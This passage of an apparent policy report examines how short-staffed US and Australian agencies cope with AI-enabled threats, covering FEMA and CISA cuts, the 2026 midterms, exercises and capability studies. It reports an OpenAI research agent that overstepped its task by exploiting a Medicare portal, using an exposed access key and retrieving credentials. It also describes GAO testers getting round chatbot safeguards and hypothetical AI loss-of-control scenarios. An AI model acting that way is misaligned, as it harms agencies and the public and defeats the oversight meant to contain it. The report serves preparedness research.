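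Even so, fewer chiefs named AI-enabled attacks as a major threat for the coming year, 55% compared with 71% in 2024. In both surveys, at most one in ten was very confident of protection against such attacks. The decline may only reflect overlap between categories, since criminals use AI for phishing, which 67% named. The later survey also closed before the 2026 break-ins by AI agents became public, so chiefs might answer differently today.

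The 63% of state chiefs who had little or no confidence in local defenses were asked about local governments and public colleges together. When a separate question asked only about the security practices of local governments, 43% answered "not very confident", 45% "somewhat confident" and nobody "very confident". Whether a majority of chiefs distrust local defenses therefore depends on which question is used.

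### Towns with no security staff

The study does not count the towns that have no computer security staff. Such towns are probably common, since many municipalities in Argonne's survey have no emergency management staff and are unlikely to employ a security specialist. For those towns, the state is the nearest source of help.

How much help local governments get depends on their state. About a fifth of state chiefs said their states were adopting a "whole-of-state" approach, in which the state also helps protect local governments, schools and other bodies outside state government. One state had used a federal grant to extend security software, staff training and checks for weaknesses to 85% of its local governments. Another has no security operations center (a team that watches networks for signs of attack), even for its own offices, and pays companies to do the work.

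Local agencies also need someone to accept free help. Several chiefs criticized the federal grant program for local cybersecurity as too complex, and one had trouble getting eligible local bodies to apply. Another said that when state analysts spot something malicious on a local network, the state can block some attacks automatically, but in many cases the analysts must get a local coordinator's approval before doing anything more. A town without security staff may have nobody who can give that approval overnight. The same chief concluded that the state would have to let software act first and have people review the results afterwards.

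Officials whom DiMolfetta (2026) interviewed for *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* said the federal retreat had hit smaller jurisdictions hardest, leaving them with fewer resources. Arizona, by contrast, could still plan to accept federal help on Election Day while relying on its own resources.

### Whether the states should lead

Part of the administration's argument is that state and local governments should do more of this work. NOTUS's *FEMA Cut Staff Without Planning for Future Work, Watchdog Says* reports that the FEMA Review Council's May 2026 proposals would give them much of the responsibility for disaster response. States already hold most emergency powers, know their own roads and hospitals, and arrive first. On this view, a smaller FEMA is intended. A spokesperson quoted in Inside Climate News' *FEMA Downsizing Exacerbates Longstanding Problems, Imperils Disaster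 Response, Federal Watchdog Says* said that FEMA was ready for the 2026 hurricane season.

The other part of the argument is that the agencies had drifted from their purpose. In the memo withdrawing its strategic plan, FEMA said the plan's goals had nothing to do with the agency's mission or the White House's priorities. The White House accused CISA of helping to suppress conservative opinions through its work on online misinformation. CISA's new strategy concentrates on threats to critical infrastructure.

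Some states have coped well without CISA. Iowa's secretary of state, Paul Pate, told CNN that his office had learned from CISA how to run tabletop exercises and teach others to run them. In West Virginia, Secretary of State Kris Warner hired a former CISA official and said he could phone his counterparts in other states. Both are Republicans, but officials of both parties told CNN they were confident they had filled the gaps before the midterms.

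States cannot replicate the federal government's national view of threats. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, argued in a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Warner Warns of CISA Election Security Cuts Ahead of Midterms* that states cannot gather intelligence and incident reports at the speed and scale they need. During the 2020 election, federal agencies combined intelligence with reports from election offices to identify an Iranian influence campaign, and CISA explained it to local officials in terms they could act on. No single state had enough information to do that. State officials who are proud of their replacements for CISA's other services also told CNN that they cannot replicate the national view.

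Replacing the services also costs more when each state buys its own. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on penetration testing alone. Pate, who is not a critic of the administration, said security costs had "just gone crazy" and called for steady funding from either the states or Washington. Former CISA specialists now offer free help through nonprofits and technology companies, but about two dozen states ban private funding of elections, and some of those laws prevent offices from accepting the help.

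The complaint about drift does not match what the administration cut. Penetration tests and security checks of polling places do not involve people's opinions online, and FEMA's resignation offers went to staff regardless of their work. A planned transfer of responsibility to the states would also have given them time and money to prepare, but the cuts began more than a year before the council reported, when most state emergency management directors were already short of staff.

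The states' advocates are therefore right about services that a state can buy or learn to provide, such as exercises and security tests, but their case is weaker for intelligence and for small offices in states that have not chosen to help them.

### What headcount leaves out

Both sides of this dispute cite staff numbers, which are a poor measure of what an agency can do because they include people who are not working. In August 2025, 34 FEMA employees signed their names to a public letter warning that the agency was losing the progress it had made since Hurricane Katrina, and DHS then placed them on leave for eight months. Employees who accepted deferred resignation could also stop work months before they left the payroll.

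Approval rules can slow an agency even when it loses no staff. From June 2025 to April 2026, the secretary of homeland security had to approve every contract and grant above $100,000, and some FEMA officials told GAO that this delayed their grants. Job titles can also overstate an agency's capacity. In April 2025, FEMA declared that every employee was an emergency manager, and it later gave each one a disaster role. This increased, on paper, the number of people it could deploy, but FEMA did not assess whether it would still be able to do its job after the change.

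A smaller agency does not always do less, since it may drop work that nobody needed or use software to do the rest faster. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* that House Democrats have asked GAO to find out which capabilities CISA lost along with its staff. That is a better question than how many people left, but GAO will have trouble answering it unless CISA recorded how quickly and how well it helped people before the cuts.

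FEMA did have a more useful measure than headcount. It set a staffing target for each of its 23 groups of disaster specialists and tracked how close each group came to meeting it. In October 2023, 13 groups were below 70% of their targets, and by November 2024 nine were. FEMA suspended the targets in 2025, and GAO could not compare later staffing gaps with earlier ones because FEMA had changed how it collected the data.

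Total staff numbers can be a poor guide to the help people receive, as the Texas floods of July 2025 showed. Early that year, as calls from earlier disasters tailed off, FEMA cut the extra staff who supported its call centers by about half. Flood survivors faced long waits and some calls went unanswered, even though FEMA's average headcount that year was the highest in GAO's table.

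## What real incidents have shown

Public agencies have faced few real tests from AI-enabled threats comparable to the Texas floods, and there is little public information about most of them. The best-documented case comes from Australia and involves an agency far larger than any county office.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on skin medicines in different parts of the state of Victoria. According to the company's account, quoted in Gibson's (2026) *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, the model had trouble finding the figures and took unauthorized actions.

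Information Age reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November at a senator's request. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

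Three months passed before the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it.

| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 days | Probably nobody |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | OpenAI |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 days | OpenAI and, from September 11, parts of the Australian government |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It discovered the break-in only because its agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, which led the company to review billions of past training and evaluation runs.

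After learning that its agent had got into a Medicare portal, OpenAI waited four weeks before emailing an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later. They began testing OpenAI's claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. According to the Guardian's reporting, collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and intelligence agency, that day. It did not ask OpenAI for more details until September 22, although the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

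Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the incident.

The email also stated that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords and keys that let people or programs into a system. Eighteen days later, the company's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email would have had no reason to replace those credentials.

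The official inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also concluded that the government had designed and tested its procedures for malicious attacks, and that those procedures did not equip staff to recognize an incident of this kind. Staff were unsure whether the incident was new, so the wider government did not consider its implications early on.

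The emails support that explanation. OpenAI said its message was about a "security vulnerability", which is what the inbox was meant to receive reports of, and Services Australia treated it as one. Its staff confirmed the flaw and began repairs within days, which is reasonably fast for a routine tip. But the message also disclosed that an AI system had already used the flaw to get in. That was a reason to call the national coordinator at once, but the agency had no procedure that prompted anyone to do so.

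A government department reviewing its own government has an incentive to blame the foreign company. But outsiders can check its conclusions against the released emails, which show that OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days.

The reviewers recommended considering a requirement that AI companies report such events by a deadline, and the government has backed all 18 of their recommendations, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident*. A deadline that runs from discovery could shorten the 29 days, but not the first 54, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Shortening those would require OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely while they work, or agencies to detect intruders themselves. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and restricted its research models' access to networks. It told an Australian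 inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian public bodies. At Victoria's health department, agents discovered an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. In New South Wales, the crime statistics bureau's public mapping tool returned configuration details and operational logs. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare was the only one of the three where access controls blocked attempts to get around them. OpenAI reported that the agents did not reach individual records at any of the three. Exposed keys are an old problem that an agency can fix without knowing anything about AI.

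Services Australia has a 24-hour security center, a chief information security officer and staff who can test its systems for weaknesses. A county that pays a contractor to maintain its website has none of these. It might not have an inbox for security tips, and anyone who did receive the email would probably have to take the company's word about what the agent had done. Outsiders also did much of the detecting in the United States, where Cable and colleagues traced the aggressive probing of CDC and state websites.

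### The outages of November 2026

The outages of November 2026 were widely noticed, but their cause was hard to find. They began on Thursday, November 12, when more than 450 million Microsoft 365 users could not send or receive email, according to the Wall Street Journal article *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026). On Friday, a failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide, and Workday, which sells human-resources software, went down. By Monday, JPMorgan Chase was having problems, as were the tools United Airlines uses to communicate with its pilots. The National Security Agency's internal network crashed on Tuesday, and Apple also had an outage.

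By the day after the FAA shutdown, officials had found no evidence of the cyberattack many people suspected, and the FBI was reportedly examining a software update, according to Kovacs (2026) in *No Signs of Hacking in FAA Ground Stop*. One day is not long enough to rule out a careful intruder, but the official view did not change as the other outages followed. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the government and the companies had no evidence of an attack or of a link between the failures.

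An attack was also unlikely from the start. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, argues from more than a decade of security reporting that large outages are almost never cyberattacks. One exception was the flood of junk traffic that took Reddit and Spotify offline a decade ago. Whittaker blames outages on decades of underinvestment and technical debt, the problems that build up from putting off repairs to old systems.

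AI may have contributed indirectly to at least one outage. AI tools now find flaws in widely used software so quickly that suppliers issue a stream of patches, which customers have to install before criminals exploit the flaws. A hurried patch can break the system it is meant to protect. According to the Associated Press, the director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching. Outsiders cannot check that explanation because the network is classified. Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI.

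Nobody used AI to do harm in these failures and no AI system misbehaved, so they do not fit the usual picture of an AI-enabled threat. Small agencies still have to deal with the consequences. If a county IT employee installs a patch immediately, it may break the emergency dispatch system, but waiting to test it leaves the system open to attack. Larger organizations can first try the patch on a spare copy of the system.

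An outage also leaves a local agency unable to tell an accident from an attack. An emergency manager who lost email that Thursday would not have known whether to disconnect the county's other systems, as an attack would require, or just wait for Microsoft to fix a mistake. Only Microsoft or the federal government could have settled the question, and many offices would normally get the answer by email, so a printed list of phone numbers would have helped more than any security software.

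Paid help was also scarce. McMillan reported that companies that respond to break-ins had so much work they were turning customers away. About two-thirds of state security chiefs say their states outsource at least some of this work, so a state could find its contractor busy when it needs help. Contracts that guarantee a response time would reduce that risk, but contractors would still have to divide a limited number of specialists among their clients.

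The Microsoft outage, which involved no attacker, began nine days after the midterm elections. Had it happened on Election Day, it would have cut off many election offices from their states and poll workers.

### The midterms as a test

The November 3 vote was the first national election since CISA cut back its election work. In one well-documented deception from the campaign season, an Iranian operation used ChatGPT to invent reporters and write their stories. The operatives tried to place the stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some published them. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who studies influence operations, said the copy "looked and felt and read authentic", according to Ahmed. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation, and reported it in early October.

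The company could detect this operation because it ran on the company's own service. Editors who saw only the finished articles had much less information. This is a concern for election offices, because clerks would ask small news outlets, among others, to publish corrections. But the outlets were spread around the world, so the case is better evidence about newsrooms than about the American election.

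Federal agencies were still issuing at least some alerts, such as the FBI's warning about candidates' cloned voices, but DiMolfetta's sources described weakening links between the federal government, the states and industry.

Poor links between these three groups matter because each sees a different part of an operation. An AI company sees the account that wrote a false message, a phone company or social network sees how far it spreads, and a clerk hears from the voters it has confused. Federal agencies used to help combine this information. Without that help, a company may still publish what it finds, as OpenAI did, but a clerk with two employees is unlikely to read its threat reports just before an election. A company that finds a false message about one county's polling places would have to work out whom to call, and emailing a general inbox that staff check once a day would be too slow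 the day before a vote.

No AI-made deception drew wide attention for disrupting the midterm vote. Democrats won sweeping victories, and the next day a county official in Arizona told his fellow Republicans to give up election denialism. By the following week, claims of fraud were losing momentum, although President Trump had wavered on whether to accept the results, according to News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026).

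Good defense is one possible explanation for the calm, since some states had replaced CISA's services and many officials had planned for trouble. Chatbots may also have helped a little. Popular chatbots that the Brennan Center tested between February and August consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, so a voter who asked one about rigged machines would probably have received an accurate answer.

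It is also possible that few people attacked. The Brennan Center found in October that chatbots would still make fake election images, so the tools were available. But people may have had little motive to use them, because confusing the voters of one county seldom changes who controls Congress.

How strongly a calm election indicates good preparation depends on how many attacks were attempted. Suppose, as an invented example, that a forged message does visible damage half the time when the election office is badly prepared and one time in ten when it is well prepared. If attackers tried this in ten counties, the chance of no visible damage in any of them would be about 35% for well-prepared offices (0.9 to the tenth power) and 0.1% for badly prepared ones, so a calm election would be strong evidence of good preparation. If attackers tried only once, the chances would be 90% and 50%, so a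 calm election would be weak evidence, and if they never tried, it would be no evidence.

Nobody appears to have published a count of attempts in 2026, and the size of the Democratic victories gave people less reason to look for them. After a close result, lawyers and reporters would have examined every complaint about a misleading call and might have found some forgeries that went unnoticed in November.

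### Attackers who had asked a chatbot

Police have found that the attackers in several recent cases had used a chatbot beforehand. In January 2025, Las Vegas police announced that the soldier who blew up a rented truck outside a hotel on New Year's Day had used ChatGPT while preparing. Federal court papers filed that June alleged that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May had asked an AI chat program about explosives.

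In both cases, investigators learned about the chatbot only when they examined the attacker's records afterwards. OpenAI said that in the Las Vegas case ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet, along with warnings against illegal acts. A search engine might have worked almost as well, so neither case proves that AI made the attack possible. The attacker's use of a chatbot did not change what the first firefighters and police to arrive had to do.

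In February 2026, an attacker carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations about gun violence. Some employees wanted to tell the police, but the company decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent danger, and it contacted the police only after the attack. It isn't clear that the chatbot helped with any planning.

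The police, who did not know about the conversations, had visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once taken away guns that they later returned. OpenAI did not know about those visits. Either set of facts could describe many people who never hurt anyone. Together they would have been more alarming, but it is impossible to say whether anyone would have acted in time.

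OpenAI later told the Canadian government that under its revised rules it would have referred the account to the police. A lower threshold will also produce more false alarms, since many more people write violent things to a chatbot than commit violence. For each referral, an officer has to identify the person, check earlier contacts and perhaps visit. A big-city police force has a unit for assessing such threats, but in a small town the job may go to whoever is on duty.

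### Events that leave no record

All of these cases became public because someone had a record and disclosed it. OpenAI kept logs of what its agents did, police seized phones and computers, and an Australian senator asked for the government's emails. An incident usually does not appear in the evidence unless someone both records and discloses it. People can run many AI models on their own computers, where no company logs their requests or could stop them. An attack prepared that way will look like an ordinary one unless police recover the computer.

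Detecting an intrusion takes staff and tools, so incidents at agencies that lack them are more likely to be missing from the record. A state agency with a monitoring team may log dozens of suspicious events in a year, while a township with no security staff logs none, even if intruders have been in its systems for months. The township would look safer in a comparison of the two. Incident counts therefore cannot show which agencies most need help, and using them to decide is likely to favor the wrong ones.

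Agencies also have reasons to keep quiet about the incidents they detect. A published review can show other attackers where the weaknesses are, expose the agency to lawsuits and embarrass the elected officials who set its budget. The federal advice to publish after-action reports is voluntary, and a clerk who hopes to be re-elected may prefer to fix the problem privately. In Australia, OpenAI's apology alone would have revealed only that the company had been slow. The official review and the emails together also revealed that the government's own procedures had failed.

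Near misses are the incidents least often recorded. If a deputy clerk recognizes a cloned voice and hangs up, probably nobody will write it down, even though it shows that the office can cope. State election offices could collect such cases cheaply by asking every county, soon after each election, how many forged messages it received and how it recognized them. The answers would supply the count of attempts that is missing for 2026, but would leave out forgeries that nobody recognized.

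## Exercises and scenario studies

Most clerks and health officers have never handled an AI-enabled attack, so they can only learn how they would cope by practicing on an invented one. Researchers can also use scenarios to study threats that have not yet happened anywhere. The results of both methods depend heavily on the organizers' or raters' initial assumptions.

### The Arizona election exercise

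On December 15 and 16, 2023, officials from 14 of Arizona's 15 counties practiced responding to AI-made attacks on the coming election. The secretary of state's office ran the exercise with the Brennan Center for Justice, the Elections Group and the Institute for the Future. Most participants formed ten teams of eight to ten people, each representing a made-up county. Election officials worked alongside county IT staff, police, emergency managers and people from CISA and the National Guard, and most of them played their real-life roles.

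Each team began with a budget for protective measures, such as anti-phishing training, backup phone and internet connections, or multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The organizers deliberately made the budgets too small to buy everything, so teams had to set priorities, as a real county must. The organizers then adjusted the game to match each team's purchases, according to *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024). A team that had bought anti-phishing training, for example, never faced the phishing attack. This treated the training as perfect, but in a real office some trained employees will still click on a bad link.

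The phishing messages seemed to come from the state's election security office and asked county staff for their login details. Another attack used a forged recording of a state official telling offices to keep polling places open because of a court order that did not exist. AI-generated photos on social media appeared to show an election official committing a crime. The organizers made all of this with online tools that were free or cheap and required no special skill. They also made fake videos of the secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, with his consent.

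Most participants did not find out which material was fake until the organizers told them at the end of the second day. By the second day, though, many were already asking callers for credentials, and they had set up group chats with the secretary of state's office and the police to check what they were hearing. One participant found the chaos "disorienting at first but easier to deal with by the second day".

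These officials had learned to check messages through a second channel, a habit that a verified contact list supports, but they had not become experts at recognizing cloned voices. The habit of checking should stay useful longer than training in how to spot visible mistakes, because forgeries have improved a great deal since 2023.

Harris and colleagues drew seven preparation steps from the exercise, most of them ordinary office work. One is to practice posting a message to all of the office's social media accounts and updating its website, which should take under 30 minutes. A clerk could run this drill, and it might reveal that only a contractor who is unavailable after hours can edit the website. Harris and colleagues also advise offices to open accounts on the major platforms, even if they don't plan to use them, and to link each one to the official website to make impersonation harder.

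### What the Arizona exercise could not show

Each Arizona team had at least eight people, while the median election office has two permanent staff. The police and the secretary of state's staff were also in the exercise and free to answer, but on the eve of a real election, a clerk might have to wait for a reply while the state dealt with calls from other counties that had received the same forgery.

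The published account describes how participants changed but omits how many teams fell for each attack, so readers cannot compare the counties or measure how much they improved. It also does not show how long the new habits lasted. Nationally, about 12% of chief election officials leave each year. At that rate, roughly a third of those who attended in December 2023 would have left by now, and their successors would need their own exercise.

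Officials can also do harm by distrusting genuine messages. Judges sometimes order polling places to stay open late, and an official who refuses to believe such an order may turn voters away. To find out whether participants can tell when to trust a message, organizers would have to mix real instructions with the forged ones and count how often participants reject the real ones as well as how often they accept the forgeries.

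### Exercises for other agencies

The best-documented AI exercises since then have been for national officials and specialists. In June 2024, CISA brought together more than 50 AI experts from government and industry at a Microsoft site in Virginia, SecurityWeek reported. They rehearsed responding to a cyberattack on an important system that uses AI, mainly to test how well companies and agencies could share information about it. Participants said such an attack would require a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

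RAND, a research organization that often works for the US government, has run a series of exercises about crises caused by very advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis, and had to recommend a national response. Such exercises may improve decisions in Washington, but they do not show whether a county could carry them out.

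Comparable AI exercises for local health departments or emergency managers are hard to find, but the United Kingdom has included local responders in a pandemic exercise. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), Exercise PEGASUS was the largest national pandemic exercise in British history, with three main days of play. It included Local Resilience Forums, the partnerships in which police, councils, health services and others plan for emergencies. The government used the first findings in its pandemic strategy of March 2026 and plans to publish a full report this winter.

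An ordinary exercise on biological attack covers nearly all the work a health department would do in an outbreak caused with the help of AI, since the department would see only the patients. The lack of AI exercises for outbreaks is therefore a less serious problem than the fact that few local health departments in the United States practice for terrorist attacks at all. Those that do could add an AI element cheaply. For example, halfway through a rehearsal of handing out antibiotics, the organizers could play a forged recording of the health officer warning people not to take them.

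### GAO's tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO investigators got feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November. Two plans were for bombings meant to cause mass casualties, and two were for attacks on the electrical grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours to produce. The platforms' safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques.

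GAO checked the plans through its own research and surveillance and by interviewing experts. The experts included the commander of a big-city bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The investigators randomly assigned the platforms to the two kinds of attack and tested each platform once. A single success shows that a safeguard can fail, but not how often. The companies told GAO that they had strengthened their safeguards since the tests.

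None of the information was new, but GAO judged that the chatbots combined it into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO notes that the time needed would vary with the topic and the user's experience, and professional investigators may be better than most would-be attackers at asking questions and judging the answers. To measure how much a chatbot adds, researchers would have to compare people who use one with similar people who have only a search engine.

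An attacker with a good plan still has to obtain materials, make something that works and avoid being noticed. ABC News reported that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to use its model to build missiles.

The most important implication for police is that they may get less warning. Someone who spends weeks planning an attack may ask an acquaintance for advice or alarm a relative in that time. If planning takes a day, police have to rely more on the stages that software cannot shorten as much, when the attacker buys supplies or visits the target. Reports of odd behaviour from shop assistants and security guards then matter more, as does having an officer available to follow them up.

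GAO's tests imply less change for the people who deal with the aftermath, whose tasks in Las Vegas and Palm Springs were the same as after any other bombing. The frequency of attacks could change, but the tests did not measure it.

GAO withheld the detailed results to prevent misuse. That is sensible, but a local bomb squad or emergency manager who reads the public version learns little about what to look for, so a federal agency would have to brief them privately. Carey (2026), in *GAO*, reported that a senator plans to hold a hearing in January.

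### How the capability-mapping pilot worked

GAO examined what attackers could gain from AI, while Mengesha and colleagues asked what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis. They avoid predicting which crisis is most likely, because governments have done this badly. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind FEMA's list of target capabilities were about terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat.

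The team therefore chose its scenarios for variety. For each of four classes of threat (loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack), it picked three yes-or-no questions. For loss of control, the questions were whether a few actors or many had the AI capability, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. The answers give eight combinations for each class, and the team looked for a published scenario to fit each one, taking the most severe when several fitted. The full matrix has 28 scenarios rather than 32, so some combinations are missing.

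Next they listed 65 capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, and rated 13 of them in a pilot. This covered 364 of the 1,820 possible pairs of capability and scenario, or one in five. The raters applied five criteria to each pair.

| Criterion | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared? | Yes or no |
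| Necessary | Would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | Three levels, from negligible to major |
| Externalities | How much harm would using it cause? | Three levels, from money and effort only to severe and lasting harm |

If a capability was not applicable, the raters left the other answers blank.

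The answers depend on when the government acts, so the team set rules for choosing the moment. Suppose that an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers on a Monday. Its developer tells the government on Thursday, and by the following Wednesday copies are running in several countries. Raters judge the effect of cutting off those computers on Thursday, when the government first learns of the need. To decide whether this capability is deployable, they consider the last moment before delay makes the action much less effective or more harmful, which here is the following Tuesday. If the government would need a new law before it could order cloud companies to shut down the machines, it could not be ready by then, so the raters would judge the capability not deployable.

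The last step was to turn the ratings into priorities, which governments will want to do in different ways. A cautious government might count the scenarios in which a capability applies, has at least a partial effect and does no severe harm. Another might count only the scenarios in which the capability would change the course of the crisis, or in which nothing could replace it. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios that pass. The researchers didn't add the criteria into one total, so high effectiveness cannot offset severe side effects.

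### What the ratings suggest

All but one of the 13 capabilities needed preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could do without preparing was larger for loss of control (62%) and concentration of power (57%) than for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%). Existing institutions already deal with outbreaks and computer break-ins, and they could take on part of the work.

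Loss-of-control scenarios also required many capabilities at once. The most demanding one required 12 of the 13, while biological scenarios required few. A response that depends on more capabilities is more likely to fail. If a government had 12 capabilities that each worked 90% of the time, independently of one another, all 12 would work together only 28% of the time (0.9 to the twelfth power). With three capabilities, the figure would be 73%. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the required capabilities may be no better off than one with none, and they apply this argument to laws on incident reporting.

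Coordination helped in almost every scenario and ranked near the top under almost every rule, but it was rarely decisive. The two leading capabilities were mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries. When the researchers counted only decisive effects, mobilizing institutions qualified in one of 28 scenarios (4%), while containing an AI system already in use qualified in nine (32%).

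Coordination takes few resources to arrange beforehand. The researchers recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking that it has working relationships with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. The Medicare break-in supports this advice, because Services Australia had no procedure for alerting the national coordinator. A small agency would benefit most from knowing one number to call for any type of incident.

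The ranking could easily change with more ratings. The research team assigned the scores itself, with at most two ratings per capability, and would need thousands of expert judgments to fill in the whole matrix. It also tried AI models as raters, but says that researchers would first have to check them against human experts. Scores for the effects of actions that no government has taken are informed guesses.

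The figure of 12 out of 13 may also be partly due to the definitions. A capability counts as necessary if the response fails without it, or without other measures that depend on it. In a long sequence of detecting, verifying, deciding and shutting down, one necessary step at the end can therefore make all the earlier steps necessary too. This may describe such a crisis fairly, but it means the high count partly reflects how the raters divided the response into steps. The team's preference for severe scenarios could also have raised the count.

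The assumption of a competent government affects the more reassuring results most. For loss of control, the pilot found large gaps even with that assumption, and a weaker government could only do worse. For biological attacks, the raters judged that existing institutions could improvise much of the response. In the United States those institutions include short-staffed health departments and a CDC much smaller than it was, so the actual gap in an American state would probably be wider than 38%.

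### The British assessment

The United Kingdom audits its own capacity through the National Capabilities Assessment, which tests the government's preparedness against a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of each risk it plans for. The 2026 edition covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged the findings, with support from the Government Office for Science. Unlike the pilot, the assessment evaluates real departments. But it is internal, and the Cabinet Office says that the government is addressing the assessment's "systemic findings" without saying what they are.

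It was also not designed for AI. The department responsible for each risk judges how likely it is to occur within the next two to five years, and the government treats AI mainly as a long-term trend that gradually weakens society. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this excludes sudden AI crises by definition, and that nobody in the British government is responsible for identifying the capabilities such crises would require. Their criticism is strongest for loss of control. The national risk register includes cyberattacks on essential services and interference in elections, so the government would be preparing for AI-enabled versions of them to some extent even if it never mentioned AI.

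For small agencies, the more relevant British project is a separate assessment of Local Resilience Forums. It started with a pilot in September 2024 on evacuation, community resilience and local coordination. Three more rounds in 2025 and 2026 covered cyber incidents, chemical and biological attacks, telecommunications failures and excess deaths, among other emergencies. The Cabinet Office says the results helped departments find gaps between local and national plans. An American equivalent would be much bigger, because the United States has more than 7,000 local emergency management agencies and Britain has only a few dozen forums.

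### Plans for a severe AI emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed study of American readiness. It uses three hypothetical emergencies to examine how the federal government would detect each one, what it could do, and where it would fail. In the first, an AI system that speeds up AI research escapes its developer's control. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model. In the third, people use a publicly released model to make biological weapons.

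For the escaping system, Wasil and colleagues recommended that the government stop its development within 48 hours, secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and gather experts. In the theft scenario, almost all the useful work has to happen before the theft, because nobody can take back a copied model. They also noted that the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks, and called for formal plans, regular drills and a clearer division of duties among agencies.

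One of the study's ten recommendations was to have at least one government hotline whose staff could recognize an AI emergency. That recommendation looks especially sound after the Medicare case, in which OpenAI's warning went to a general inbox. Other parts of the study are out of date. For example, it depended on reports that companies had to make under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

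Mengesha and colleagues say that the study by Wasil and colleagues, RAND's October 2025 planning outline and a British report from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience each examine only one class of threat. That is unfair to Wasil and colleagues, who covered three threats, although they used only one scenario for each and did not test whether their advice would hold if the details changed.

The RAND outline, by Boudreaux and three colleagues, deals only with loss of control. An earlier RAND report on the same subject, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommends better protection of model weights and stronger safety cultures at AI companies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which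 it would be impossible. If it is impossible, an emergency response cannot solve the problem, and governments should instead invest immediately in resilience, so that an AI system has fewer weak points to attack.

Local agencies can contribute more to resilience than to containment. A county cannot shut down a runaway AI system, but it can change exposed passwords, install patches and keep paper copies of its emergency contacts. These measures would also help against ordinary criminals, so the county can start on them without first deciding how likely a loss of control is.

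A September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that the UK government lacked the legal powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied heavily on companies' voluntary promises, according to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Nathan Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon. The report proposes an approach modeled on British biosecurity policy. The government would gather information about threats, prevent those it could, test the whole country's readiness with AI companies taking part, and have the power to act in an emergency. That power would let ministers demand information from companies, direct their actions and restrict access to a model.

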